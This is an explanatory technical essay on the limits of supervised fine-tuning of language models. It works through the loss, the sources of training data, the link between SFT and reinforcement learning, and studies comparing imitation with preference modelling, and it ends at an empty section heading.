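# Limits of Supervised Fine-Tuning by Imitation: Judging Quality and Coping with Unfamiliar Prompts

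## What does supervised fine-tuning train a model to do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on pairs of prompts and reference answers, also called demonstrations, to make the model more likely to produce those answers. A prompt may be a question, a request for code or a whole conversation so far. SFT is usually the first step in post-training, which is what developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text.

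Critics say that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model no signal about whether answers other than the demonstrated one are good or bad, and that the model's performance can collapse when a prompt differs from the form seen in training. Both criticisms are based on the loss that SFT minimises.

### The loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Muse Glimmer, for example, has a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens (Meta, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026). Given any sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. In pretraining, developers produce a base model by running the model over a very large body of text and adjusting its parameters to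 give the actual next token a higher probability.

A base model continues text, which is often different from answering. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", an example from RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, since quiz questions tend to come in lists. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that next-token prediction also has no built-in preference for true or useful text.

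SFT keeps the pretraining loss and changes the text. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reference answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. SFT minimises the average, over all training pairs, of the cross-entropy loss, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write as a sum over the answer:

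$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the reference answer to the France prompt, "Paris.", has three tokens: "Paris", the full stop, and a marker that ends the answer. The model currently gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025), so here it is 0.08. The loss is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 2.53, which is also −log 0.08. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's probability rises to 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.02.

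Many programs divide the loss by the number of tokens. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) converts such averages into probabilities for the correct token, with a loss of 2.3 corresponding to about 0.1 and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165.

The probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the probability of "Paris" lowers the probability of other tokens. These include both "Lyon", which is wrong, and "The", which could have begun the equally good answer "The capital of France is Paris". The formula has no term that distinguishes between them.

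Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the training loss, so the model learns to predict answers, not prompts. During training, the model predicts each token from the reference answer's earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. This practice, known as teacher forcing, lets the hardware process all positions at once. In use, though, the model has to continue from its own tokens.

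If a training set pairs one prompt with answer A three times and answer B once, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25. SFT therefore trains a model to imitate the habits of whoever wrote the reference answers, in proportion to how often those habits appear. It is up to the people who assemble the data to judge whether the habits are good.

### Where the reference answers come from

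Human writers originally produced the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. According to the RLHF Book, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples were among the best available soon after ChatGPT's release. Large sets written by models now work better on most tasks, and about a million prompts are enough to prepare a model for the later stages of training.

Stronger models write much of this material. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on mathematics and science answers from Kimi K3, proofs from DeepSeek V4 Pro and competitive programming data from GLM-5.2, all built by other companies. NVIDIA discarded reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens. Meta mixed human and synthetic data for Muse Glimmer. It kept answers from its larger model, Muse Spark, only if they scored above a reward threshold, and in some synthetic recordings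 of successful tasks it did not train on the bad steps, such as faulty tool calls.

A model can also supply its own reference answers if a filter removes the bad ones. For *Aryabhata* (2025), a mathematics model for India's JEE engineering entrance exam, the developers sampled four solutions per question and kept those whose final answer matched the known one. This left about 350,000 solutions to about 100,000 questions. Another 31,470 questions had no reference answer because none of the sampled solutions was correct.

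In each of these pipelines, a person or program judges quality before training, and the rejected answers don't enter the loss. The model is then trained to imitate whatever answers remain, correct or not. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same 14-billion-parameter base model was fine-tuned separately on two sets of 19,000 worked solutions to identical prompts, one with only correct final answers and the other with only incorrect ones. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first model scored 52.75% and the second 41.67%. The developer's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 10%. Wrong solutions evidently contain a good deal worth imitating, but training on them teaches the model to imitate their flawed steps too.

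### What SFT is good for, and what follows it

SFT's clearest strength is teaching format. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model meant to use a search engine. Before SFT, its queries were malformed and every attempt failed the format check. SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples fixed this.

SFT is also stable. In one of Verma's runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps without incident, while the share of tokens predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. It can be cheap as well. No Starch Press estimates that three passes over 100,000 examples with a 7-billion-parameter model take 10 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost $20 to $50.

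However, only the early gains from SFT are inexpensive. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports that SFT on 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 60% on the 2024 AIME. The company estimated by extrapolation that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts and cost roughly as much as reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and high-scoring answers become more likely. It needs attempts that differ in score. Verma reports a run whose reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because every attempt failed, leaving nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore often do a small amount of SFT before RL, called a "cold start". The cold start in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a project on operations research, used 1,410 verified examples and 25 updates. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model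 that popularized this approach, used thousands of long worked solutions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits this cold start with setting the output format and preventing the language mixing and repetitive loops that RL produced without it.

Current pipelines vary considerably after that. Nemotron 3.5 Super went through SFT, then RL, then a stage that merged several specialist models into one. Muse Glimmer learned from Muse Spark between SFT and RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models that each went through fine-tuning and then RL before being combined by distillation. An earlier version had used more RL instead of distillation. The order can also differ, as in *Limite 1B* (2026), which interspersed short SFT stages among RL runs. Some reasoning models stop at SFT on a teacher's solutions, using data sets that *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) puts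 at about 10,000 to more than a million examples.

### Three training signals

Preference training, which often comes between SFT and RL, uses pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. Developers can train the language model on the pairs directly, or use them to train a preference model that gives the better answer a higher score. When its scores are used in RL, the preference model is called a reward model. If a program can check an answer, for instance by running code against tests, that program (a verifier) can provide the score.

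| Training signal | Data for one prompt | Effect of an update | Where the judgement of quality enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to copy (SFT) | A reference answer | Raises the probability of that answer | In the choice of data, before training |
| A comparison (preference training) | Two answers, one marked as better | Favours the better answer over the worse | In the mark |
| A score (RL) | The model's own answers, each with a number | Favours high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones | In the number |

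SFT can be written as a special case of RL. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) starts from an objective that weights the log-probability of each answer by its reward. If every reward is +1 and the data is fixed, this objective is the negative of the SFT loss. Because every example gets the same reward, the reward doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. The constant positive reward also explains SFT's stability, because a log-probability can't exceed zero and the objective therefore has an upper bound. With negative rewards there is no upper bound, because the objective keeps growing as the probability of a bad answer approaches zero.

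The signals also differ in where their text comes from. On-policy data are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data come from elsewhere. A model's "policy" is the rule by which it gives each possible answer a probability. Thinking Machines compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns only who won. It compares SFT on a teacher's answers to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but arise in positions a novice rarely reaches. SFT gives feedback on every token, while RL typically gives one number per answer. On-policy distillation, which Meta and DeepSeek used in the pipelines above, combines the two by having a teacher model grade each token of an answer the student model wrote.

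SFT need not be off-policy. Aryabhata's self-generated solutions were close to on-policy when training began, though a fixed data set becomes more off-policy as the model changes.

### The two complaints, stated exactly

The first complaint is that the SFT loss holds no information about whether some other answer is nearly as good as the reference answer, better, or dangerously wrong. For a given prompt, the loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) observes that, in the usual sequence, training doesn't include bad outputs marked as bad until the final stage.

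The second complaint is that models perform poorly on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts, meaning prompts that differ from the training data. Whether the complaint holds depends on how they differ. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) found little agreement on a formal definition and separated background shift, such as a change of genre, from semantic shift, such as a new category of thing to recognise. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that in RL the label means that training and test conditions differ but doesn't identify what changed.

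The changes that count as out-of-distribution vary widely in practice. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that accuracy fell after a mild change, replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign in a task about prices. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) uses the same term, in a single paragraph, for a card game, street navigation, unseen classes of document, medical questions and translation into languages absent from training. A model might cope with one of these changes and fail at another, so a claim of collapse means little unless it specifies whether the wording, format, rules, difficulty, subject or language changed.

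The weaker version of the complaint is that accuracy drops on OOD prompts, which is true of most machine learning. The stronger version is that it drops further after SFT than after RL. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces this stronger view to a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues and its slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". It also notes that many of the comparisons behind the view measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it extends a new one to unfamiliar cases. Researchers also disagree about whether the objective or the data is to blame.

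### A signal without judgement, a model with some

Reading the formula is enough to verify the first complaint, but not to conclude that a model trained by SFT cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The loss describes only what one stage of training adds. The model also has what it learned in pretraining, from text that includes corrections, reviews and arguments over who is right. Developers of reward models rely on this earlier learning. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), they usually start with a language model because it already has the understanding of text that scoring requires.

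A fine-tuned model can still fail to do what its training examples demonstrate. Verma's search model was trained on thousands of expert examples in which a person looked at thin results and searched again. Given a real question, it searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma thinks it had learned what searching looks like but not when to search again. This is one anecdote, and it doesn't show whether the model couldn't recognise poor results or recognised them but didn't act on them.

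Experiments on hidden states, the internal vectors from which a model computes its next token, suggest that a model can encode whether an answer is good without reliably writing good answers. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trained a classifier on the hidden states of ordinary language models, and it separated correct from incorrect answers well. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) uses a simpler method, with a linear gate and a linear score for each token, to pick the best of several candidate answers. Both methods need outside information about which answers are right to train the added component. They show that hidden states carry usable information about quality, but not that the model uses this information when it writes.

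## Why does copying good answers not teach which answers are good?

Fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of human-written text, whereas developers want text that people judge to be good. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made this point in an influential 2020 paper on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and gave three reasons why the two goals differ. First, the fine-tuning objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing one synonym over another. Second, it rewards the model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. Third, a model writing on its own encounters contexts that differ from those in training.

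Many of the demonstrations in the project's data were poor. They were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and the project's labellers gave top marks to only 23% of them.

Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the point about errors before large language models, in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*. They were discussing speech recognition and translation, where the same loss treats all alternative outputs as equally wrong, however close they are to the right one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) restate Stiennon's version in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, using hallucination as the major error and a poorly chosen synonym as the minor one.

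### Four candidate answers

Take the prompt about the capital of France again, this time with the reference answer "The capital of France is Paris." To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model can give only four answers: the reference, a correct paraphrase ("It is Paris."), a fluent falsehood ("The capital of France is Lyon.") and nonsense. Now compare two models:

| Candidate answer | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
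|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fluent falsehood | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Nonsense | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **SFT loss** | **0.92** | **0.92** |
| **Chance of a correct answer** | **0.8** | **0.5** |

Both models have a loss of −log 0.4, or about 0.92, because the loss depends only on the probability of the reference answer. A worse model can even have a lower loss. If the inaccurate model moves 0.05 of its probability from nonsense to the reference, its loss falls to 0.80, but its chance of answering correctly is still only 0.55.

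In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that when a model is fine-tuned on preferred answers, a lower SFT loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a competitor's.

SFT still makes both models more accurate, because the reference is correct and training moves probability to it. Suppose each model computes one adjustable score per candidate and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A step of SFT raises the reference's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the reference's probability, and lowers every other candidate's score in proportion to that candidate's probability. After one step of size 1, the accurate model's chance of a correct answer rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and the inaccurate model's rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

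The same step makes the accurate model slightly worse at telling the remaining answers apart. Its probability for the paraphrase falls from 0.40 to 0.23 and for the falsehood from 0.10 to 0.08, so the paraphrase goes from four times as likely as the falsehood to about three times. SFT lowered the paraphrase's probability more only because the model had given it a higher probability to begin with. Norouzi's phrase "equally wrong" is right in that an answer's quality doesn't affect how much SFT lowers its probability, but the size of the drop does depend on the model's current probabilities.

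If training continues until the loss reaches zero, the model gives the reference answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is enough when a program can verify that the reference is as good as an answer can be, as with code that passes every test. It isn't enough when the goal is something like efficiency, because there may be a faster program than the reference, and SFT pushes the faster program's probability towards zero along with those of the slower ones.

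### SFT as reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward

Section 1 described SFT as RL on fixed data in which every example gets a reward of +1. The same update can also be written in terms of answers sampled from the model, which shows what reward answers outside the dataset get. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a short derivation.

For a prompt $x$ with reference answer $y^*$, the gradient of the SFT loss is

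$$\nabla_\theta L = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

The first step is to write this as a sum over all possible answers $y$. An indicator, $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$, equals 1 for the reference and 0 for anything else, so only one term survives:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sum_y \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Next, multiply and divide each term by the model's own probability for that answer, which changes nothing:

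$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A sum weighted by the model's probabilities is an average over answers that the model samples, so

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\; \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

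The policy gradient, the basic update in RL, is the average of $r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over sampled answers, where $r$ is the reward. The minus sign in the SFT gradient is there because SFT descends its gradient, while RL climbs the policy gradient. SFT therefore has the form of a policy gradient in which the reward is 1 for reproducing the reference exactly and 0 for any other answer, and each answer is weighted by one over its probability.

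Under this reward, "It is Paris." gets 0, and so do "The capital of France is Lyon.", a string of nonsense, and an answer better than the reference. A person marking the answers would give "It is Paris." full credit, and so would RL with a correctness check. The table below shows the push on each candidate's score under imitation and RL. In the RL columns, either correct answer gets a reward of 1.

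| Candidate answer | Accurate model: SFT | Accurate model: RL on correctness | Inaccurate model: SFT | Inaccurate model: RL on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | +0.6 | +0.08 | +0.6 | +0.20 |
| Correct paraphrase | −0.4 | +0.08 | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| Fluent falsehood | −0.1 | −0.08 | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| Nonsense | −0.1 | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

In both models, RL makes the paraphrase more likely and the falsehood less likely, while SFT makes both less likely, with the larger reduction for whichever one the model currently favours.

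The inverse weight explains how SFT can learn from answers the model would almost never produce. Suppose a reference has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8. The model would write that exact answer about once in five billion attempts, so RL with an exact-match reward would essentially never find it. In the formula, the inverse weight of about five billion cancels this rarity. Wu and colleagues call the RL form a "theoretical lens", since in practice SFT doesn't sample answers and the program supplies the reference directly.

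They also attribute SFT's weaker generalisation to the weight, arguing that unlikely references produce excessively large gradients. In the four-answer model, SFT's push on the reference's score is $1-p$, which never exceeds 1, so it is large only relative to the push from RL. With an exact-match reward and no inverse weight, RL's push would be $p(1-p)$. For a reference with a probability of 0.001, SFT's push is 0.999, close to its maximum, while RL's would be about 0.001.

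Wu and colleagues propose cancelling the weight by multiplying each token's loss by its probability. Even if this improves generalisation, it doesn't teach the model which answers are good, because the paraphrase and the falsehood both still get a reward of zero.

An exact-match reward also gives a model credit for reproducing the words of a judgement, whether or not it can make that judgement. For example, some reference answers contain phrases such as "Let me recheck". *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained by SFT write such phrases fluently but seldom go on to correct their errors.

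### Why rejected answers can become more likely

In the four-answer model, every answer except the reference loses probability, but real models can behave differently. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports a pilot study with OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with one answer that people chose and one that they rejected for each prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the model on only the chosen answers and tracked the log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected ones. Both rose together, and the rejected answers sometimes ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

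Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in the rejected answers' probability to the loss having no penalty for those answers. The missing penalty explains why training didn't stop the rise, but not what caused it. Probabilities add up to one, so if the chosen answer becomes more likely, the combined probability of all other answers must fall. The rejected answer becomes more likely only if something links it to the chosen one.

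One link is shared wording. The true and false answers about France both begin with "The capital of France is". A base model might be unlikely to begin that way, since it could continue with another quiz question instead. Suppose it gives this opening a probability of 0.1, followed by "Paris" at 0.8 or "Lyon" at 0.05. SFT on the true answer teaches the model both to answer in a full sentence and to say "Paris". Suppose the opening rises to 0.6 and "Paris" to 0.9, while "Lyon" falls to 0.03. Ignoring the full stop, the whole answers change as follows:

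| Answer | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| "The capital of France is Lyon." | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 |
| All other answers | 0.915 | 0.442 |

The false answer is now more than three times as likely as before, even though the model has become less likely to produce "Lyon" at the word that makes the answer true or false. The extra probability came from responses that resemble neither the true answer nor the false one, such as further quiz questions.

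Answers can also affect each other without having the same opening, because the same parameters produce all of them. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse what one small training step on a reference does to the probability of some other answer. To a first approximation, the change is the product of three factors:

- the gap between the model's current predictions and the reference, which sets the direction of the update;
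- a measure of how similarly the two answers depend on the model's parameters, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel;
- the model's current probabilities for the other answer, which convert changes in score into changes in probability.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability that it labels a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but hardly affects its predictions for images that look different. In a language model, training on one answer likewise raises the probability of similar answers. A rejected reply in the same conversational style as the chosen one is similar in many respects, and the kernel measures this sort of similarity regardless of whether the reply is true or harmless. They suggest the same mechanism may explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one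 question with facts or phrases it learned from the answer to another.

The ORPO observation is weaker evidence than it may seem that SFT damages a model's judgement. In the worked example above, the false answer became more likely, but the true answer went from 16 to 30 times as likely as the false one. Two rising curves show that training on good answers doesn't suppress bad ones, while the gap between the curves shows whether the model has become better or worse at telling them apart. The study also covers only one small model and one dataset.

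Yin and colleagues report a different pattern for code. They trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 examples and measured the probabilities of several kinds of answer every 100 updates. The preferred answers became steadily more likely under SFT, and the researchers say that confidence in all other answers fell because probabilities must add up to one. However, only the total probability of the other answers has to fall, so individual ones can still rise, as "Lyon" does in the table.

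The two reports may describe different stages or amounts of training. Early on, a model learns the general form of an answer, which makes every answer of that form more likely. As the loss on a training prompt approaches zero, the probability of every answer except the reference must fall toward zero, even if it rose at first. A new prompt has no reference answer to force this fall, so bad answers that became more likely may stay that way.

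### What unlimited data would change

So far, each prompt has had one reference answer. Defenders of the loss can reply that this is a fault of the data, and that copying would separate good answers from bad ones if there were enough data.

Section 1 gave a small case of this, in which the loss was lowest when the model matched how often answers A and B appeared. In general, if a demonstrator writes answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, the average SFT loss is

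$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The first term, the entropy of the demonstrator's answers, doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrator's, and is zero only when they are identical. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best result is therefore an exact copy of the demonstrator's distribution. A careful demonstrator almost never writes a dangerous answer, so the copy almost never does either.

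This breaks the tie between the accurate and inaccurate models. Suppose the demonstrator writes the reference 50% of the time and the paraphrase 49% of the time, mistakenly writes the falsehood 1% of the time, and never writes nonsense. The accurate model's average loss is 0.93, and the inaccurate model's is 1.60. The loss now favours the paraphrase over the falsehood because the demonstrator wrote the paraphrase far more often.

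In the single-reference case, $p$ puts all its probability on one answer. Its entropy is zero, and the divergence is −log of the probability the model assigns to the reference, as Norouzi and colleagues show. A model that fits this target perfectly gives zero probability to every other answer, whether it is a paraphrase of the reference or nonsense.

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* that if each prompt came with many reference answers, their relative frequencies could correct the model's probabilities, but that most datasets have only one answer per prompt. The trained model therefore has no direct supervision for comparing plausible answers and has to rely on generalisation.

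However, a model can learn a lot about which answers are good by generalising across prompts. It sees thousands of questions about geography, history and science, nearly all with true answers in varied wording. It can learn from these that demonstrators generally answer truthfully, then apply this to a prompt for which it has seen one reference or none. The argument from the loss doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that two models can fit the references equally well even if just one of them has learned to generalise this way.

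In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues question whether the classical case for the loss applies to fine-tuning. They accept that the loss is optimal when a model is trained from scratch, but they note that a pretrained model already has relevant knowledge and that the reference answers may be long and noisy.

### Why frequency is not quality

Even a perfect copy of the demonstrator would have learned how often people write each answer, which is not the same as how good the answer is. The two can differ because the same advice can be worded in many ways. Suppose an expert gives good advice 95% of the time, in 100 equally common wordings, and brushes the question off with "Ask your doctor" the other 5% of the time. Each good answer then has a probability of 0.0095, while "Ask your doctor" has a probability of 0.05, about five times as high.

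Sampling answers from a model that matched this expert would also give good advice 95% of the time, but always choosing its most probable answer would give the brush-off every time. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) argues that likelihood and quality can diverge in this way for any model that represents a distribution over text, and that degenerate outputs "might not be due to model error". For some prompts, the most likely output of Alpaca and Guanaco, two fine-tuned chat models, was an empty answer. This tended to happen when the models spread probability over many possible replies.

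An exact copy also repeats the demonstrators' mistakes as often as they make them. Filtering the data helps, but only up to a point, which Zhang and Ranganath calculate for a common method. A model writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and SFT trains the model on the winners. Even with unlimited data and perfect training, the new model's win rate against the original is

$$0.5 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q),$$

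averaged over prompts, where $q$ is the chance that a given answer beats a random answer from the original model, and the variance is taken over the original model's answers.

For example, suppose half of the original model's answers are good and half are bad, a good answer always beats a bad one, and a coin toss settles ties. A good answer then has a $q$ of 0.75 and a bad one has 0.25, so the variance is 0.0625 and the win rate is 62.5%. A model that always gave good answers would win 75% of the time. The win rate is lower because both answers are bad in a quarter of the pairs, so a bad answer wins and goes into the training set, and SFT copies it just as it copies the good ones.

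In the same study, SFT came close to its predicted win rate. RL from human feedback has a better theoretical optimum, but it fell well short of its predicted win rate because it was hard to optimise, so training on a better objective doesn't guarantee a better model.

The rarity of an answer also doesn't show how bad it is. A demonstrator may never write one answer because it is dangerous, and never write another only because it is phrased oddly. Both have a frequency of zero, so a model couldn't learn which is worse even from unlimited demonstrations.

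In a finite dataset, nearly all possible answers to a prompt have a frequency of zero. A vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁵³ sequences of ten tokens, and no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of them. The data for a prompt provide no ranking of the answers nobody wrote. Any ranking a fine-tuned model gives them comes from its pretraining and from what it learned on other prompts.

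Developers can rank the alternatives by grading them. Norouzi and colleagues trained on both the reference and variations of it, sampling each variation $y$ with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$. Here $r$ is a reward for closeness to the reference, and $\tau$ controls how widely the samples spread around it. At $\tau = 0$ the method is ordinary SFT. The method improved both speech recognition and translation, and it worked best when the model rarely saw the original references.

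Their reward was based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. "The capital of France is Lyon." is one word edit from the reference, and "It is Paris." is four. With $\tau = 1$, the false answer would get about 20 times as much training weight as the correct paraphrase. Edit distance works well for speech recognition, where there is usually one right transcript, but a question with many right answers needs a grader that can recognise them.

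## Can a model trained only on good answers rank answers by quality?

Researchers can test this in two ways. In likelihood ranking, they give the model a prompt and two answers, compute the probability it assigns to each answer, and count the more probable one as its choice. They can also ask the model which answer is better.

A model can rank answers wrongly by probability but still judge them correctly when asked. For example, it might give "The capital of France is Lyon." a higher probability than "It is Paris." because the false answer has the more usual form, yet still choose Paris when asked which is true.

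Three studies from 2021 to 2024 measured likelihood ranking directly, on models much weaker than today's. They mostly scored an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by its average log-probability per token:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Without the averaging, long answers are at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole. The 100-token answer in the earlier example, at 0.8 per token, has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A 50-token answer at 0.7 per token comes to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, so it is nearly 90 times as likely despite its lower average.

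### The same data, with and without the worse answers

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic compared SFT, which they call imitation learning, with preference modelling. They used language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters and datasets that pair a better answer with a worse one.

For imitation, they trained a model on only the better answer in each pair. For preference modelling, they trained a model to output a single score $r$ after the last token of an answer, using the loss

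$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right),$$

which is small when the better answer scores much higher than the worse one. Both models then ranked new answers, the preference model by its score and the imitation model by average log-probability. The imitation loss was the usual sum over tokens, but averaging at the ranking stage made the comparisons considerably more accurate when answers differed in length.

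Askell and colleagues divided their tasks into "ranked" ones, where quality is a matter of degree, and "binary" ones, where an answer is either right or wrong.

| Task | Better answer and worse answer | Kind | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | The summary that human raters preferred, and the other one | Ranked | Preference modelling, by far |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible continuation of an event, and a less sensible one | Ranked | Preference modelling, by far |
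| Utilitarianism | The more pleasant of two scenarios, and the less pleasant one | Ranked | Preference modelling |
| Code correctness | A function that passes its tests, and one that fails | Binary | Little difference |
| Lambada | The right last word of a passage, and a wrong one | Binary | Little difference |
| Four ethics tasks | The right label for a case, and the wrong one | Binary | Little difference |

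On the ranked tasks, preference modelling also tended to improve more with model size than imitation did. The summaries came from the OpenAI project that Stiennon and colleagues described, and were split into 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing.

In the most elaborate experiment, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories, kept each function's name and description, and discarded the code. Models of several sizes wrote new versions, which the researchers ran against the original tests. They trained the imitation model on versions that passed and the preference model on pairs of passing and failing versions. For each function in the test set, a model then wrote 100 more versions, which the imitation and preference models each ranked. The two models' top-ranked versions were about equally likely to pass.

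### Why right-or-wrong tasks came out nearly even

Askell and colleagues explain the split between graded and right-or-wrong tasks by what imitation has to copy. If quality is a matter of degree, a developer can train only on the best answers, which leaves little data, or include many mediocre ones, which the model then learns to imitate. For example, a model that imitates the better of two poor summaries still learns to write poor summaries. A preference model can learn from the same pair what makes one summary better, without learning to write like either. This problem does not arise when answers are simply right or wrong, because every right answer is worth copying.

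The four ethics tasks have a simpler explanation, which is that the reference answer is itself a judgement. The prompt describes a case, and SFT trains the model to produce the correct label, such as "acceptable". Suppose the model gives the two possible labels scores of $s_{\text{good}}$ and $s_{\text{bad}}$, and gives almost no probability to any other text. The SFT loss is then

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{good}}}}{e^{s_{\text{good}}} + e^{s_{\text{bad}}}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{good}}}\right).$$

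With only two labels, the fine-tuning loss has the same form as the preference loss. Raising the probability of one label lowers the probability of the other, so training a model to copy the right label also trains it to judge between them. The near-tie on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether copying good summaries teaches a model to judge summaries.

Learning to copy good answers also helps a model rank two answers that differ at a single point, as the "Paris" and "Lyon" answers did. *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the right and wrong answers about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger differ only in the final token. But two summaries of the same post may share hardly any phrases, so their probabilities also reflect differences in wording and style that have nothing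 to do with quality.

The imitation model also had an advantage on code, because Askell and colleagues had already trained their code models on 100 billion tokens of Python. They contrast their result with experiments on mathematics problems from the same year, in which a trained verifier gained more from additional data than imitation did. Those experiments used thousands of times less data, which probably made the imitation model weaker.

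On code, the preference model's top choice did not, in some runs, become steadily more reliable as the number of candidates grew, which Askell and colleagues describe as a robustness failure. They also acknowledge that the line between the two kinds of task is blurry. Code either passes its tests or fails them, but programs that pass can still differ in quality. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on working programs can tell an elegant one from a clumsy one.

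### A bigger gap on Stack Overflow

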